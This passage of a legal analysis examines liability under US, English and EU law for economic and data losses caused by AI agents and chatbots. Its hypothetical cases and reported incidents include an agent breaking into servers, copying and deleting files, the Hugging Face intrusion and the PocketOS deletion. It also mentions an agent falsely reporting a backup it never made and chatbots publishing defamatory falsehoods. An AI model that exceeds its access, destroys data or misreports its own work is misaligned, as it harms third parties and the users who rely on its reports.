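| Claim | What Delta alleges | What it has to prove beyond ordinary carelessness |
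|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence | Testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error | CrowdStrike failed to take even slight care |
| Computer trespass | CrowdStrike installed the update although Delta had opted out of automatic updates | CrowdStrike knew it had no authority |
| Fraud, in a narrowed form | CrowdStrike falsely promised not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers | CrowdStrike made the promise dishonestly |

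Transportation Today reports that the judge dismissed the fraud claim outright. The two accounts probably describe different parts of the same ruling, since the judge rejected the claim over statements made before the contract of 30 June 2022 but let a smaller one stand. Delta had already withdrawn its product-liability claim.

Ellerbe didn't decide whether CrowdStrike had done anything wrong, because a Georgia judge can't dismiss a claim at this early stage unless it is certain to fail. But the ruling does show that a customer with a capped contract should try to prove gross negligence, since Georgia courts generally don't enforce clauses that excuse it. If CrowdStrike had tested the update reasonably well and still missed the error, Delta would have had great difficulty getting past the cap. How much Delta can recover therefore depends heavily on whether it can prove gross negligence.

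The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage when CrowdStrike (2026) reported to investors on the quarter ending in April 2026. That quarter, the company recorded $18.1 million of expenses, after insurance, for the outage and related matters. The total covers all the lawsuits and inquiries, but it is more than CrowdStrike's lawyer thinks the company owes Delta.

CrowdStrike also gave customers discounts, extra products and longer subscriptions after the outage. This partly supports leaving such losses to contract, because a supplier that wants to keep its customers has a reason to compensate them even when no court requires it. CrowdStrike had no such reason to compensate the airlines' passengers, who were not its customers.

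Some passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. They wanted the cost of new flights, hotels and taxis, and pay for missed work, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). They had no contract with CrowdStrike, so their case could have tested the rule in *Robins*. Instead, a federal judge in Texas dismissed it under the Airline Deregulation Act, which prevents states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal in a single word. The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Chiem's *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (2026).

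The same thing could happen to the shop in Case A. Congress used very similar wording in a 1994 statute on road freight, which also covers freight brokers. A logistics firm could argue that a negligence claim about late delivery is an attempt to regulate its services, and a court might accept this without considering *J'Aire*. If the firm itself carried the goods between states, another federal law could give the shop a claim for delay, but the shop usually couldn't recover lost sales unless the firm knew of that risk when it took the job.

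### Break-ins and lost data

The company in Case D might also sue for trespass to chattels, the traditional tort for interference with someone's movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff, and Intel spent time trying to block them. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against Intel because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor interfered with how they worked, and wasted staff time was not an injury to the computers.

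After *Hamidi*, the agent's copying of files in Case D is unlikely to support a claim for trespass to chattels in California. The deleted files are better evidence of damage, although the deployer could point out that every machine still works. The tort also requires an intentional act, and no human told the agent to enter the machines.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines damage to include any impairment of data, so the argument about property does not arise. The losses it covers include the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the data, so the whole 400,000 in Case D could count. A victim can normally bring a civil claim if its losses reach $5,000 within a year.

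The victim would have difficulty proving intent. The least demanding of the Act's main provisions on damage requires that someone *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage and loss. That person must have intended the access, but need not have intended the damage or even been careless about it. If the deployer gave its agent a harmless task and learned of the intrusion afterwards, nobody working for the deployer intended the access. The victim would have a better argument if the deployer's staff had seen the agent inside the victim's servers and let it continue.

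The Act is even less useful against the developer. It expressly bars civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, and a claim that a developer carelessly built an agent prone to breaking into computers looks very much like one. State computer-crime laws don't have to contain the same exclusion. Georgia's lets victims recover lost profits, but it requires knowledge that the access was unauthorised. Delta could allege such knowledge because people at CrowdStrike decided to send the update, but the company in Case D can't point to a similar decision.

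That leaves negligence, which again raises the question of whether deleted files are damaged property. American courts have disagreed about this in insurance cases. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of custom settings from a distributor's computers during a power cut as physical damage. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeal court held that a business had suffered no physical loss when a mistake during an update destroyed its database. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles how tort law would treat Case D. If a court followed the Arizona decision, the company could sue a careless deployer for at least the cost of restoring the files, without needing an exception to the economic loss rule. The cost of investigating the copied files would be harder to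 recover.

The company could try the same argument against the developer, but would have to show that the developer was careless in building or releasing the model. When the developer also runs the agent, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim can also rely on carelessness in running it.

Pennsylvania has recognised a duty to protect data, but it is one that employers owe to their employees. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals stole personal and financial details of about 62,000 current and former employees from a hospital group and used some of the details to file false tax returns. The employees sued for their financial losses. The state's highest court held that the employer owed them a duty of care because it had required them to provide the information and had stored it on computers connected to the internet. The economic loss rule didn't bar the claim because this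 duty existed independently of any contract.

This reasoning would help someone whose details leak from a deployer that collected them, such as the customer whose private information an agent emails out while handling a complaint. It doesn't fit Case D, where the deployer never asked the company for its data. Under the same reasoning, if the files the agent copied contained employees' bank details, the employees could sue the company for storing them insecurely, while the company might be unable to recover anything from the people behind the agent.

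Political pressure may get some victims paid anyway. Eastland reports that on 9 October 2026 the Trump administration's new AI task force told developers to act swiftly to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models. It threatened unspecified consequences for those that didn't. But the warning doesn't give the company in Case D a legal claim for its 400,000.

### False reports

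Defamation, the tort of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement, has long covered financial losses even when no property is damaged. A private person or firm can usually win by proving that the publisher was careless, but a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

The first important American ruling on a chatbot, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), went against the claimant, a radio host named Mark Walters. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation, and ChatGPT falsely told him that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the organisation's money. The journalist soon found that this was false and didn't publish it.

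A Georgia judge rejected Walters's claim without a trial, for three reasons. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because OpenAI had warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told the journalist it couldn't open the document. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it acted with actual malice. He had also suffered no loss.

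A dispute in Minnesota is much closer to Case E. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google in 2025 because Google's AI-generated search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts after seeing the claim, and it is seeking at least $110 million. These customers were checking a firm they might hire, whereas the journalist in *Walters* was testing a chatbot, and Google put the answer at the top of the page. Google moved the case to federal court, which sent it back to Minnesota's courts. Another claim, by the activist Robby Starbuck against Meta, settled in August 2025 without a ruling on these issues.

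The firm in Case E has a fairly strong claim against the deployer. The deployer's agent published the report to the public, and it looks careless to publish an accusation of official wrongdoing that no one has checked. Readers had no reason to treat the report as an experimental answer from a chatbot. The deployer might invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but that defense fits poorly because the deployer's own agent wrote the report. The firm would mainly have difficulty proving how many customers left because of the report. Courts sometimes presume that a defamatory statement caused harm, but if the subject is of public concern, the U.S. Constitution allows this only when the claimant proves actual malice.

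The developer has better defences. It didn't choose to publish the report, and it may have warned the deployer that its model makes mistakes. The judge in *Walters* was also impressed by OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, and another developer could offer similar evidence. Ramakrishnan thinks a claim against a developer would be plausible at least where it published a model for download without trying to prevent harmful answers, and the model then falsely told a user that an innocent person was a convicted arsonist.

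The firm probably couldn't avoid these problems by suing for ordinary negligence instead. Ramakrishnan notes that even the courts that allow negligence claims for damaged reputations tend to reject them when the claimant is really complaining about a defamatory statement.

### What California's AB 316 changes

In all of these cases, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The deployer in Case D might otherwise have argued that the agent's own decision to break in broke the causal link between the deployer's carelessness and the company's loss.

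A defendant can still raise other defences, including that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party should share the blame. The claimant must also prove everything it had to prove before AB 316. The law creates no duty of care and doesn't add lost money to the kinds of harm that negligence law covers, so the shop in Case A would still have to satisfy the six factors in *J'Aire*.

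AB 316 also doesn't relieve claimants of proving the defendant's state of mind where a claim requires it. California's computer-crime law lets victims sue only over access that the defendant knew was unauthorised. A deployer that denies having known about the break-in is disputing part of that claim rather than blaming the agent. And a state law can't change what a claimant has to prove under the federal hacking statute. AB 316 probably matters most in Case E, where the firm already has a recognised claim and the deployer would most want to argue that no human wrote the report.

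A broader change could come from the American Law Institute, which announced a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. The project will produce "principles", which give the Institute more freedom to recommend new rules than a restatement does. Unless those principles propose a different rule for lost money, a judge who consults the Institute's work to decide Case A will start from the 2020 Restatement. Under that Restatement, the logistics firm had no general duty to protect the shop's sales.

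## Whether English law compensates the victims

English courts also reject most claims for financial loss caused by carelessness, and they have been less willing than courts in California or New Jersey to make exceptions for strangers. Their main exception depends on whether the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's financial interests, a test that is awkward to apply when the defendant's software acted unsupervised.

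### A power cut and a cracked house

*Spartan Steel*, the Birmingham power-cut case, is still good law, so a claimant has to connect each sum to damage to its own property.

*Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1991) settled that a defect harming only the building itself does not count as damage, so the resulting loss is purely economic. Mr Murphy's house stood on a badly designed concrete raft, which the council had approved on the advice of engineers. The walls cracked, and he sold the house for £35,000 less than it would have been worth in sound condition. Seven judges in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously rejected his claim against the council on this ground. They overruled the House's more generous 1978 decision in *Anns v Merton*.

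A business that buys an unreliable agent is in Murphy's position and, as in the United States, normally needs a claim in contract.

### Taking responsibility for someone else's money

The main exception to the rule comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and asked through its own bank for a reference from the client's bank, Heller. Heller replied that the client was good for its ordinary business. The client then collapsed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who gives information or advice can owe a duty of care without a contract, if he has assumed responsibility for it and the other person relies on it. But the agency's claim failed, because Heller had given the reference "without responsibility".

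*Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990) limited who can rely on a statement, and for what purpose. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts reported a profit of £1.3 million when, Caparo alleged, they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The auditors owed Caparo no duty because they had prepared their report to help shareholders supervise the company's management, whereas Caparo had used it to make an investment decision. A claimant must show the defendant knew that the statement would reach the claimant, or a limited group including the claimant, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that the claimant was likely to rely on it for that purpose.

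The victim must also show that relying on the statement was reasonable. In *NRAM v Steel* (2018), a Scottish case that English courts follow, a borrower's solicitor emailed the lender that her client was repaying its whole loan, when it was repaying only part. The lender released all its security without checking its own file, and later lost about £370,000. The UK Supreme Court rejected its claim because the solicitor could not reasonably have expected a commercial lender to act on her email without checking.

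Another decision from that year concerned the Playboy Club in London, which lost about £800,000 after a bank carelessly vouched for a gambler. The club had asked for the reference through a sister company, without revealing that the reference was for the club. The Supreme Court held that the bank owed the club nothing, because it had taken responsibility only towards the company that asked. A user whose agent collects information without saying whom it represents could lose a claim in the same way.

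Under these tests, the developer of a general-purpose model will rarely owe a stranger a duty of care, because it doesn't know who will read a given answer or what decision the reader will make. The developer of a tool that only checks tenants' finances for landlords is much closer to Heller's position, since it knows the audience and the transaction. Deployers are closer still when their agents write to identifiable people.

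Disclaimers are less likely to defeat a claim than they were in 1964. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can exclude liability for financial loss caused by its carelessness only so far as the exclusion is reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes could still defeat a claim by making it unreasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer.

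### The late delivery in Case A

The shop in Case A would probably lose a negligence claim. Its goods arrived intact, so the lost sales are pure economic loss, and the logistics firm dealt only with the supplier.

The shop's best precedent is *White v Jones* (1995), in which a solicitor was so slow to prepare a new will that his client died before signing it. The client's two daughters each missed out on £9,000. The House of Lords ruled by three votes to two that they could sue the solicitor, although they had never hired him. One reason was that nobody else could have made him pay, because the dead man's estate had lost nothing. That reason doesn't apply in Case A, because the supplier can sue the logistics firm for breaking their contract, and the shop can sue the supplier if it promised a delivery date.

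The shop might also be able to enforce a term of the logistics firm's contract with the supplier under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, if the contract identifies the shop and the term is meant to benefit it. But businesses often exclude the Act in their standard terms, and it gives no such right under most international transport contracts.

The result could be different if the agent had emailed the shop a guaranteed delivery date and the shop had therefore cancelled a back-up order. The logistics firm would then have made a statement to a known reader for an obvious purpose, and the shop would have had no file of its own to check. The shop could claim the profit it would have made on the back-up order. An agent that sends confident messages to everyone involved in a shipment may therefore create duties that a booking system that sends no messages would not.

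### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on a business's liability for its chatbot is Canadian. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

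In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation made through Air Canada's chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

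An English court would probably reach the same result. Air Canada would have a slightly better argument under *NRAM*, because the correct policy was one click away. But a grieving customer is very different from a bank that ignores its own loan file. An English customer could also use the Misrepresentation Act 1967. Under the Act, a business whose false statement leads someone to contract with it must prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A company that never tested its chatbot would find that difficult to prove.

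*Moffatt* is much less useful to a victim who wasn't the business's customer, because the tribunal based the duty of care on the customer relationship. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts, even in Canada.

### The Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, has tried to predict how English courts will handle such claims. It published a legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind the courts, but they have often cited the group's earlier work on cryptoassets.

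The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and its statement covers only harm that nobody set out to cause. The law firm A&O Shearman's detailed account, *AI liability*, lists the difficulties it associates with autonomy: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, reasoning that nobody can inspect, and users' limited control over the results.

The Taskforce largely restates the existing rule on pure economic loss. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which describes the draft, reports that a claim for such loss generally requires a "special relationship" in which the defendant assumed responsibility. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce's position changed little in the final version.

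Whittaker, a member of the expert group that advised on the Taskforce's work, summarises the rest of it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. The Taskforce confirms that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person, but an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. This doesn't help the shop in Case A, because the employee who set up the booking agent owed the shop no duty either.

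Some duties are non-delegable, meaning that a defendant remains responsible for them even if it hands the work to someone else. A hospital trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool, even after taking every reasonable precaution, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. These duties mostly protect people such as patients and employees from physical harm. A company whose servers an AI agent entered has no comparable relationship with the agent's deployer.

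The Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of their models. It compares a developer that knows people may misuse its model to a knife manufacturer that knows some customers will stab people. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a model could do far more widespread damage. The Taskforce accepts that a developer could occasionally be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it released a system without suitable safeguards and knew what harm the system could do.

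The Taskforce thinks an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks of harm. It cites *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that developers who maintained cryptocurrency software owed duties to the coins' owners. The case is weak support, because the claimant dropped it before trial. A&O Shearman points out that the Taskforce's view seems to penalise a developer for fixing its product, but the firm expects the risk of being sued for not fixing it to matter more.

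When a chatbot makes a false statement, the Taskforce asks on whose authority it appeared to speak. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it will usually be responsible for the answers, as Air Canada was. The developer is unlikely to be treated as having made the statement. The buyer in Case B, where the deployer is bankrupt, would therefore have little prospect of a successful negligent misstatement claim against the developer.

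Two accounts of the Taskforce's view of highly autonomous agents seem to conflict but can both be true. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A&O Shearman reports that courts may struggle to impose liability for very autonomous systems unless they develop the existing law. When no human controls each step, the developer is the more obvious party to blame, but it is harder to show that the developer could have foreseen what the system did.

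### Who benefits from the law's flexibility

Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's main conclusion that England has a "well-developed flexible common law system" that has coped with new technology before. This is convincing where a patient's radiologist relied on a faulty tool, or a client's accountant let an agent invent figures. The professional already owes a duty of care, so a court only has to decide what counts as careful use of AI.

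The argument is much less convincing for strangers who have lost only money. English judges develop negligence law by analogy with earlier cases, and in the cases closest to Case A the claimant lost. A trial judge who sympathised with the shop could not simply depart from *Spartan Steel* or *Murphy*. The Supreme Court could, but the history of *Anns* makes that less likely, because the House of Lords widened liability in that case and then overruled it in *Murphy*.

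If a foundation-model developer owes no duty to the victim and its contract excludes liability to the deployer, the deployer or application developer bears the whole loss. A&O Shearman calls these companies the "squeezed middle". In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, objects that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to prevent the harm.

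Using this flexibility also costs money. The loser of an English lawsuit normally pays much of the winner's legal costs, except in small claims, usually those worth up to £10,000. Someone with a dispute like Moffatt's can therefore sue at little financial risk. But if no court has decided the legal point, a company that wants 400,000 for a break-in may have to risk a large part of that sum to find out whether it has a claim.

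### Whether lost data is lost property

A claimant who has lost data could avoid most of these problems by persuading a court that the data was property. The main obstacle is *OBG v Allan* (2007). Receivers whose appointment turned out to be invalid took over a construction company and dealt with its contracts. The company sued them for conversion, the tort of treating someone else's goods as one's own, which does not require carelessness. The House of Lords ruled by three to two that conversion covers only physical things. Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, was unwilling to make people who had acted in good faith strictly liable for pure economic loss.

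The Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to data in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014). A firm that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database could not withhold it until the publisher paid, because the right to keep customers' goods until they pay applies only to things that someone can physically possess.

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical things, and rights that a person can enforce in court, such as debts. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, something can be property even if it belongs to neither group. The Act leaves the courts to decide what qualifies. Its main target was cryptocurrency, which resembles a physical object in that only one person can control a given coin at a time. An ordinary file lacks this feature because anyone with access can copy it. The Act therefore strengthens the position of someone whose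 agent sends away his bitcoin, but it probably doesn't make a deleted customer list count as property. It also doesn't change the limits that *OBG* set on conversion.

The company in Case D has a better argument: the agent damaged the disks. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage after he deleted and altered files on a university computer network. It did so because the disks were physical property and he had rearranged their magnetic particles, making the disks less useful to their owners. The hacking happened before the Computer Misuse Act 1990 made such conduct a separate offence, and a civil court need not follow this reasoning. If it did, the company could sue for damage to its own servers. PocketOS would have had more trouble with this argument, because somebody else owned the disks that held its data.

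Suppose the company spent 150,000 of the 400,000 restoring deleted files and 250,000 finding out what the agent had copied. It could claim the 150,000 as the cost of repairing its property. Copying changes nothing on the disk, so the company could recover the 250,000 only to the extent that it needed the same investigation to restore the files safely.

The victim would still have to prove carelessness. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm their AI causes autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. The attack on Hugging Face, which began two days after the Taskforce published its statement, has made foreseeability much easier to prove. A deployer that gives an agent hacking tools and an internet connection can hardly claim that a break-in was unforeseeable. The developer of a general-purpose model has a better defence, unless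 its own tests had shown the same behaviour.

Other English claims add little in Case D. Unlike the American hacking statute, the Computer Misuse Act gives victims no right to sue. The company could obtain a court order to stop anyone from using its confidential files. But to get damages for breach of confidence, it would normally have to show that the defendant knew or had notice that the information was confidential. A deployer unaware of the break-in had neither knowledge nor notice.

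### People whose details leak

Data-protection law gives individuals a much stronger claim than negligence does. If an agent emails someone's bank details to a thief, that person can seek compensation from the organisation responsible for handling the details, for both the stolen money and distress, without showing a duty of care or damaged property. The Taskforce left data protection out of its statement, along with competition law, intellectual property and the economic torts, such as deliberately harming a business by unlawful means. The economic torts require intention, so they have little bearing on a statement about accidental harm. Data protection is a more significant omission because it would be many people's best claim.

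English law compensates victims poorly when an agent exposes many people's data at once. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked without consent. He suggested damages of £750 each, about £3 billion in total, for loss of control over their data. The Supreme Court unanimously stopped the claim. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, each user had to show financial loss or distress, and Lloyd had deliberately avoided proving anything about individuals so that he could sue for all of them together.

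A newer law applies, but claimants must still show some damage. Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims* reports that the Supreme Court has taken a case on whether modest distress after a data breach is enough. Lawyers told Law360 that the decision could make mass claims possible again.

Procedure is a large part of the problem. *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, by the left-leaning think tank IPPR, argues that British court rules reinforce corporate power by making it hard to sue technology companies. In April 2026 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, began a project on consumer class actions. It asked for initial responses by 30 October (Crown Office Chambers, *How will the Law Commission's consumer class actions project alter the litigation*, 2026), so any new system is probably years away.

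### The false report in Case E

The firm in Case E has the best claim of the three. In English defamation law, the publisher has to prove that the statement was true, and the claimant does not have to prove that the publisher was careless. Whittaker reports that the Taskforce expects businesses using AI to publish material to be liable as commercial publishers in most cases, and thinks several common defences will be unavailable if no human reviewed the text. The public-interest defence, for example, requires the publisher to have reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest, and it is hard to identify anyone who held that belief if nobody at the deployer read the report.

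Other defences protect people who only helped to distribute a statement, or who run a website where others post. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, note that it is unclear how these apply to text written by AI. These defences seem poorly suited to a deployer whose own agent wrote and published the report.

The firm's main difficulty is that, under the Defamation Act 2013, a business can sue only if the statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. Problems of proof could therefore prevent the firm from having a claim at all in England, whereas in the United States they mainly affect how much it recovers. Cancelled orders that mention the investigation would be the best evidence, and the firm should collect them quickly because it normally has only a year to sue.

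Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a claim against the developer depends on whether the developer "published" the report. A developer that only supplied the model to the deployer has a good argument that it didn't. A company that shows its own model's answers directly to the public, as Google does with its search summaries, would find that much harder to argue.

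### What the Law Commission would change

Strict product liability currently provides no remedy in any of these cases. Pure software probably isn't a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which, according to Legal 500, excludes both pure economic loss and damage to business property.

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) included the question of whether damage should cover destroyed or corrupted data. The Commission's consultation paper, *Product liability*, provisionally proposes that victims could claim for data that a defective product destroyed or corrupted. Software and AI systems would count as products however the customer received them, and courts could presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to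 act on it before the law changed.

The key proposals do not include compensation for pure economic loss, so the shop in Case A would gain nothing. The company in Case D has a stronger claim because the agent deleted files, but it would face two problems. First, the proposals would extend cover for property damage to things that people use both privately and for work, but not to purely business property, and the Commission may well exclude purely business data too. Second, the company could not claim for files that were only copied, because they were neither destroyed nor corrupted. The clearest beneficiary would be someone whose household agent deletes his family photographs, though it is hard to say how much money he should receive for them.

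The government may go further on break-ins. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". It has not said whether victims could sue. The consultation is about insecure technology, so the company in Case D might gain a claim against the maker of the software the agent broke in through, but still have none against the agent's developer.

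## What European Union rules add for lost data and lost money

Germany and France each have their own tort law, but as members of the European Union (EU) they must also follow its rules. The EU has never harmonised tort law as a whole, but it has set common rules on a few subjects. Those on defective products and personal data matter most here. Both can help a private person whose files an agent destroys or leaks, but they offer almost nothing to a company that has lost money.

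### Software as a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by their defective products, even if they took every care. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that day. An agent released earlier stays under the 1985 directive unless someone later modifies it substantially. An update that gave a chatbot control of the user's files might count as a substantial modification if it added a danger and the developer's original risk assessment had not foreseen the change.

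EU rules now expressly treat software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Developers therefore can't argue, as they do in the United States, that a model is not a product.

The victim can often choose between several defendants. The company that built the agent is a manufacturer, and so is a company that only sells it under its own brand. A deployer that only uses someone else's agent is not a manufacturer. If a faulty model made the agent defective, the model's developer is liable too, as the maker of a component. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Any of these defendants may have to pay the full amount, and none can rely on a liability cap in its terms of use.

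The directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside any business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

An agent that a company develops for its own use may also count as a product if the company first uses it commercially in the EU. But this wouldn't help a victim like Hugging Face, because only human beings can claim for their losses under the directive.

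### Private files, business files and lost money

Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data, unless someone uses the data for professional purposes.

The directive's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, give the example of files deleted from a hard drive. The victim can claim the cost of restoring the files, but has no financial loss if they can be recovered for free from a back-up.

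The directive's exclusion for work use is stricter for data than for property. It covers a laptop used for both work and private life, but not a spreadsheet used for both. The stated reason is the risk of too many lawsuits, a practical version of Cardozo's worry about unlimited liability. The spreadsheet's owner might argue, as the prosecution did in *Whiteley*, that the agent damaged the disk itself. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would leave the separate rule on data with almost no purpose.

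According to the recitals, pure economic loss and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability "by themselves". This wording leaves some room for financial claims, because a victim whose private data was destroyed by an agent can claim all the financial losses that follow. If an agent deletes the only copy of the key to someone's cryptocurrency savings, the owner can probably claim for the lost coins. Customers who came to collect rental cars after the PocketOS deletion could not claim this way, because the missing bookings were business data.

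None of the victims in the five cases could claim under the directive, because those in Cases A, D and E are businesses, and the buyer in Case B and the investor in Case C lost only money. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank briefing, expects the directive to apply to AI agents but notes that the harm they do may often be intangible or purely economic, such as the earnings from a job someone didn't get. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from an AI agent. The directive does not make the seller of an agent pay for lost money.

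### Proving a defect

People who can claim must still prove their damage, a defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so a product that works poorly is not necessarily defective. For example, picking dull photographs for an album does not make an agent unsafe, but deleting the originals arguably does.

Warnings don't make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by blaming the agent's autonomy. Under the recitals, one that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

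Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has. The manufacturer may also have to compile new documents and present them in a form the court can easily understand. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

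- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A missing log can count if the law required one.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. When proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, claimants need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and they don't have to explain how the AI system works inside. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but the presumptions still go further than the optional inference that Ramakrishnan proposes for American juries.

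A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect using the best knowledge available while it controlled the product. Developers may well try this defence when a model does something new. It will be weak when an agent deletes files, because incidents like the one at PocketOS are now well known.

### Wrong advice and wrong actions

Information, unlike software, is not a product. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) concerned an Austrian newspaper column that recommended treating rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that she had no claim under the 1985 directive, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its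 medium. She could still try to prove fault under national law.

The new directive keeps the distinction by excluding the content of digital files, such as e-books. It does not settle what happens when software generates the content.

Deleted files are the easy case because the program's own operation does the damage, without anyone having to read or believe anything. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the developer can compare the answer to the newspaper column on horseradish. The user can reply that the newspaper would have been physically the same with a correct article, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer comes from the way the product works. The user's argument seems better, but the Court of Justice has not yet decided the point.

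Some outputs fall between false information and malfunction. Suppose an agent falsely reports that it has backed up a user's photographs, and the user then deletes the originals. The user deleted them and the agent only supplied information, but that information was about the agent's own work, so a court would have good reason to call the false report a malfunction.

The distinction makes no difference for purely financial losses. The invented product facts in Case B and the false report in Case E would not lead to compensation even if a court treated the text as part of the product.

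### Compensation for leaked personal data

Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people harmed by a breach of the regulation claim compensation, even if they have lost only money. They can claim from the organisation that controls the data, and sometimes from a company that handles it on that organisation's behalf. As in England, the claim can include money stolen after an agent leaks someone's bank details. But the data must concern an identifiable person, so a company can't use Article 82 to protect its trade secrets. A developer that supplied the model and never handled the data is usually not liable.

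Victims can also claim for distress. The leading ruling is *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), from 2023. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to predict people's political sympathies. A man it linked to a particular party was upset and claimed €1,000. The Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove actual damage as well as a breach of the GDPR, but that national courts can't require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

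Later rulings have clarified what counts as damage:

- After hackers published data about millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough (C-340/21, 2023). The agency had to prove that its security measures were appropriate.
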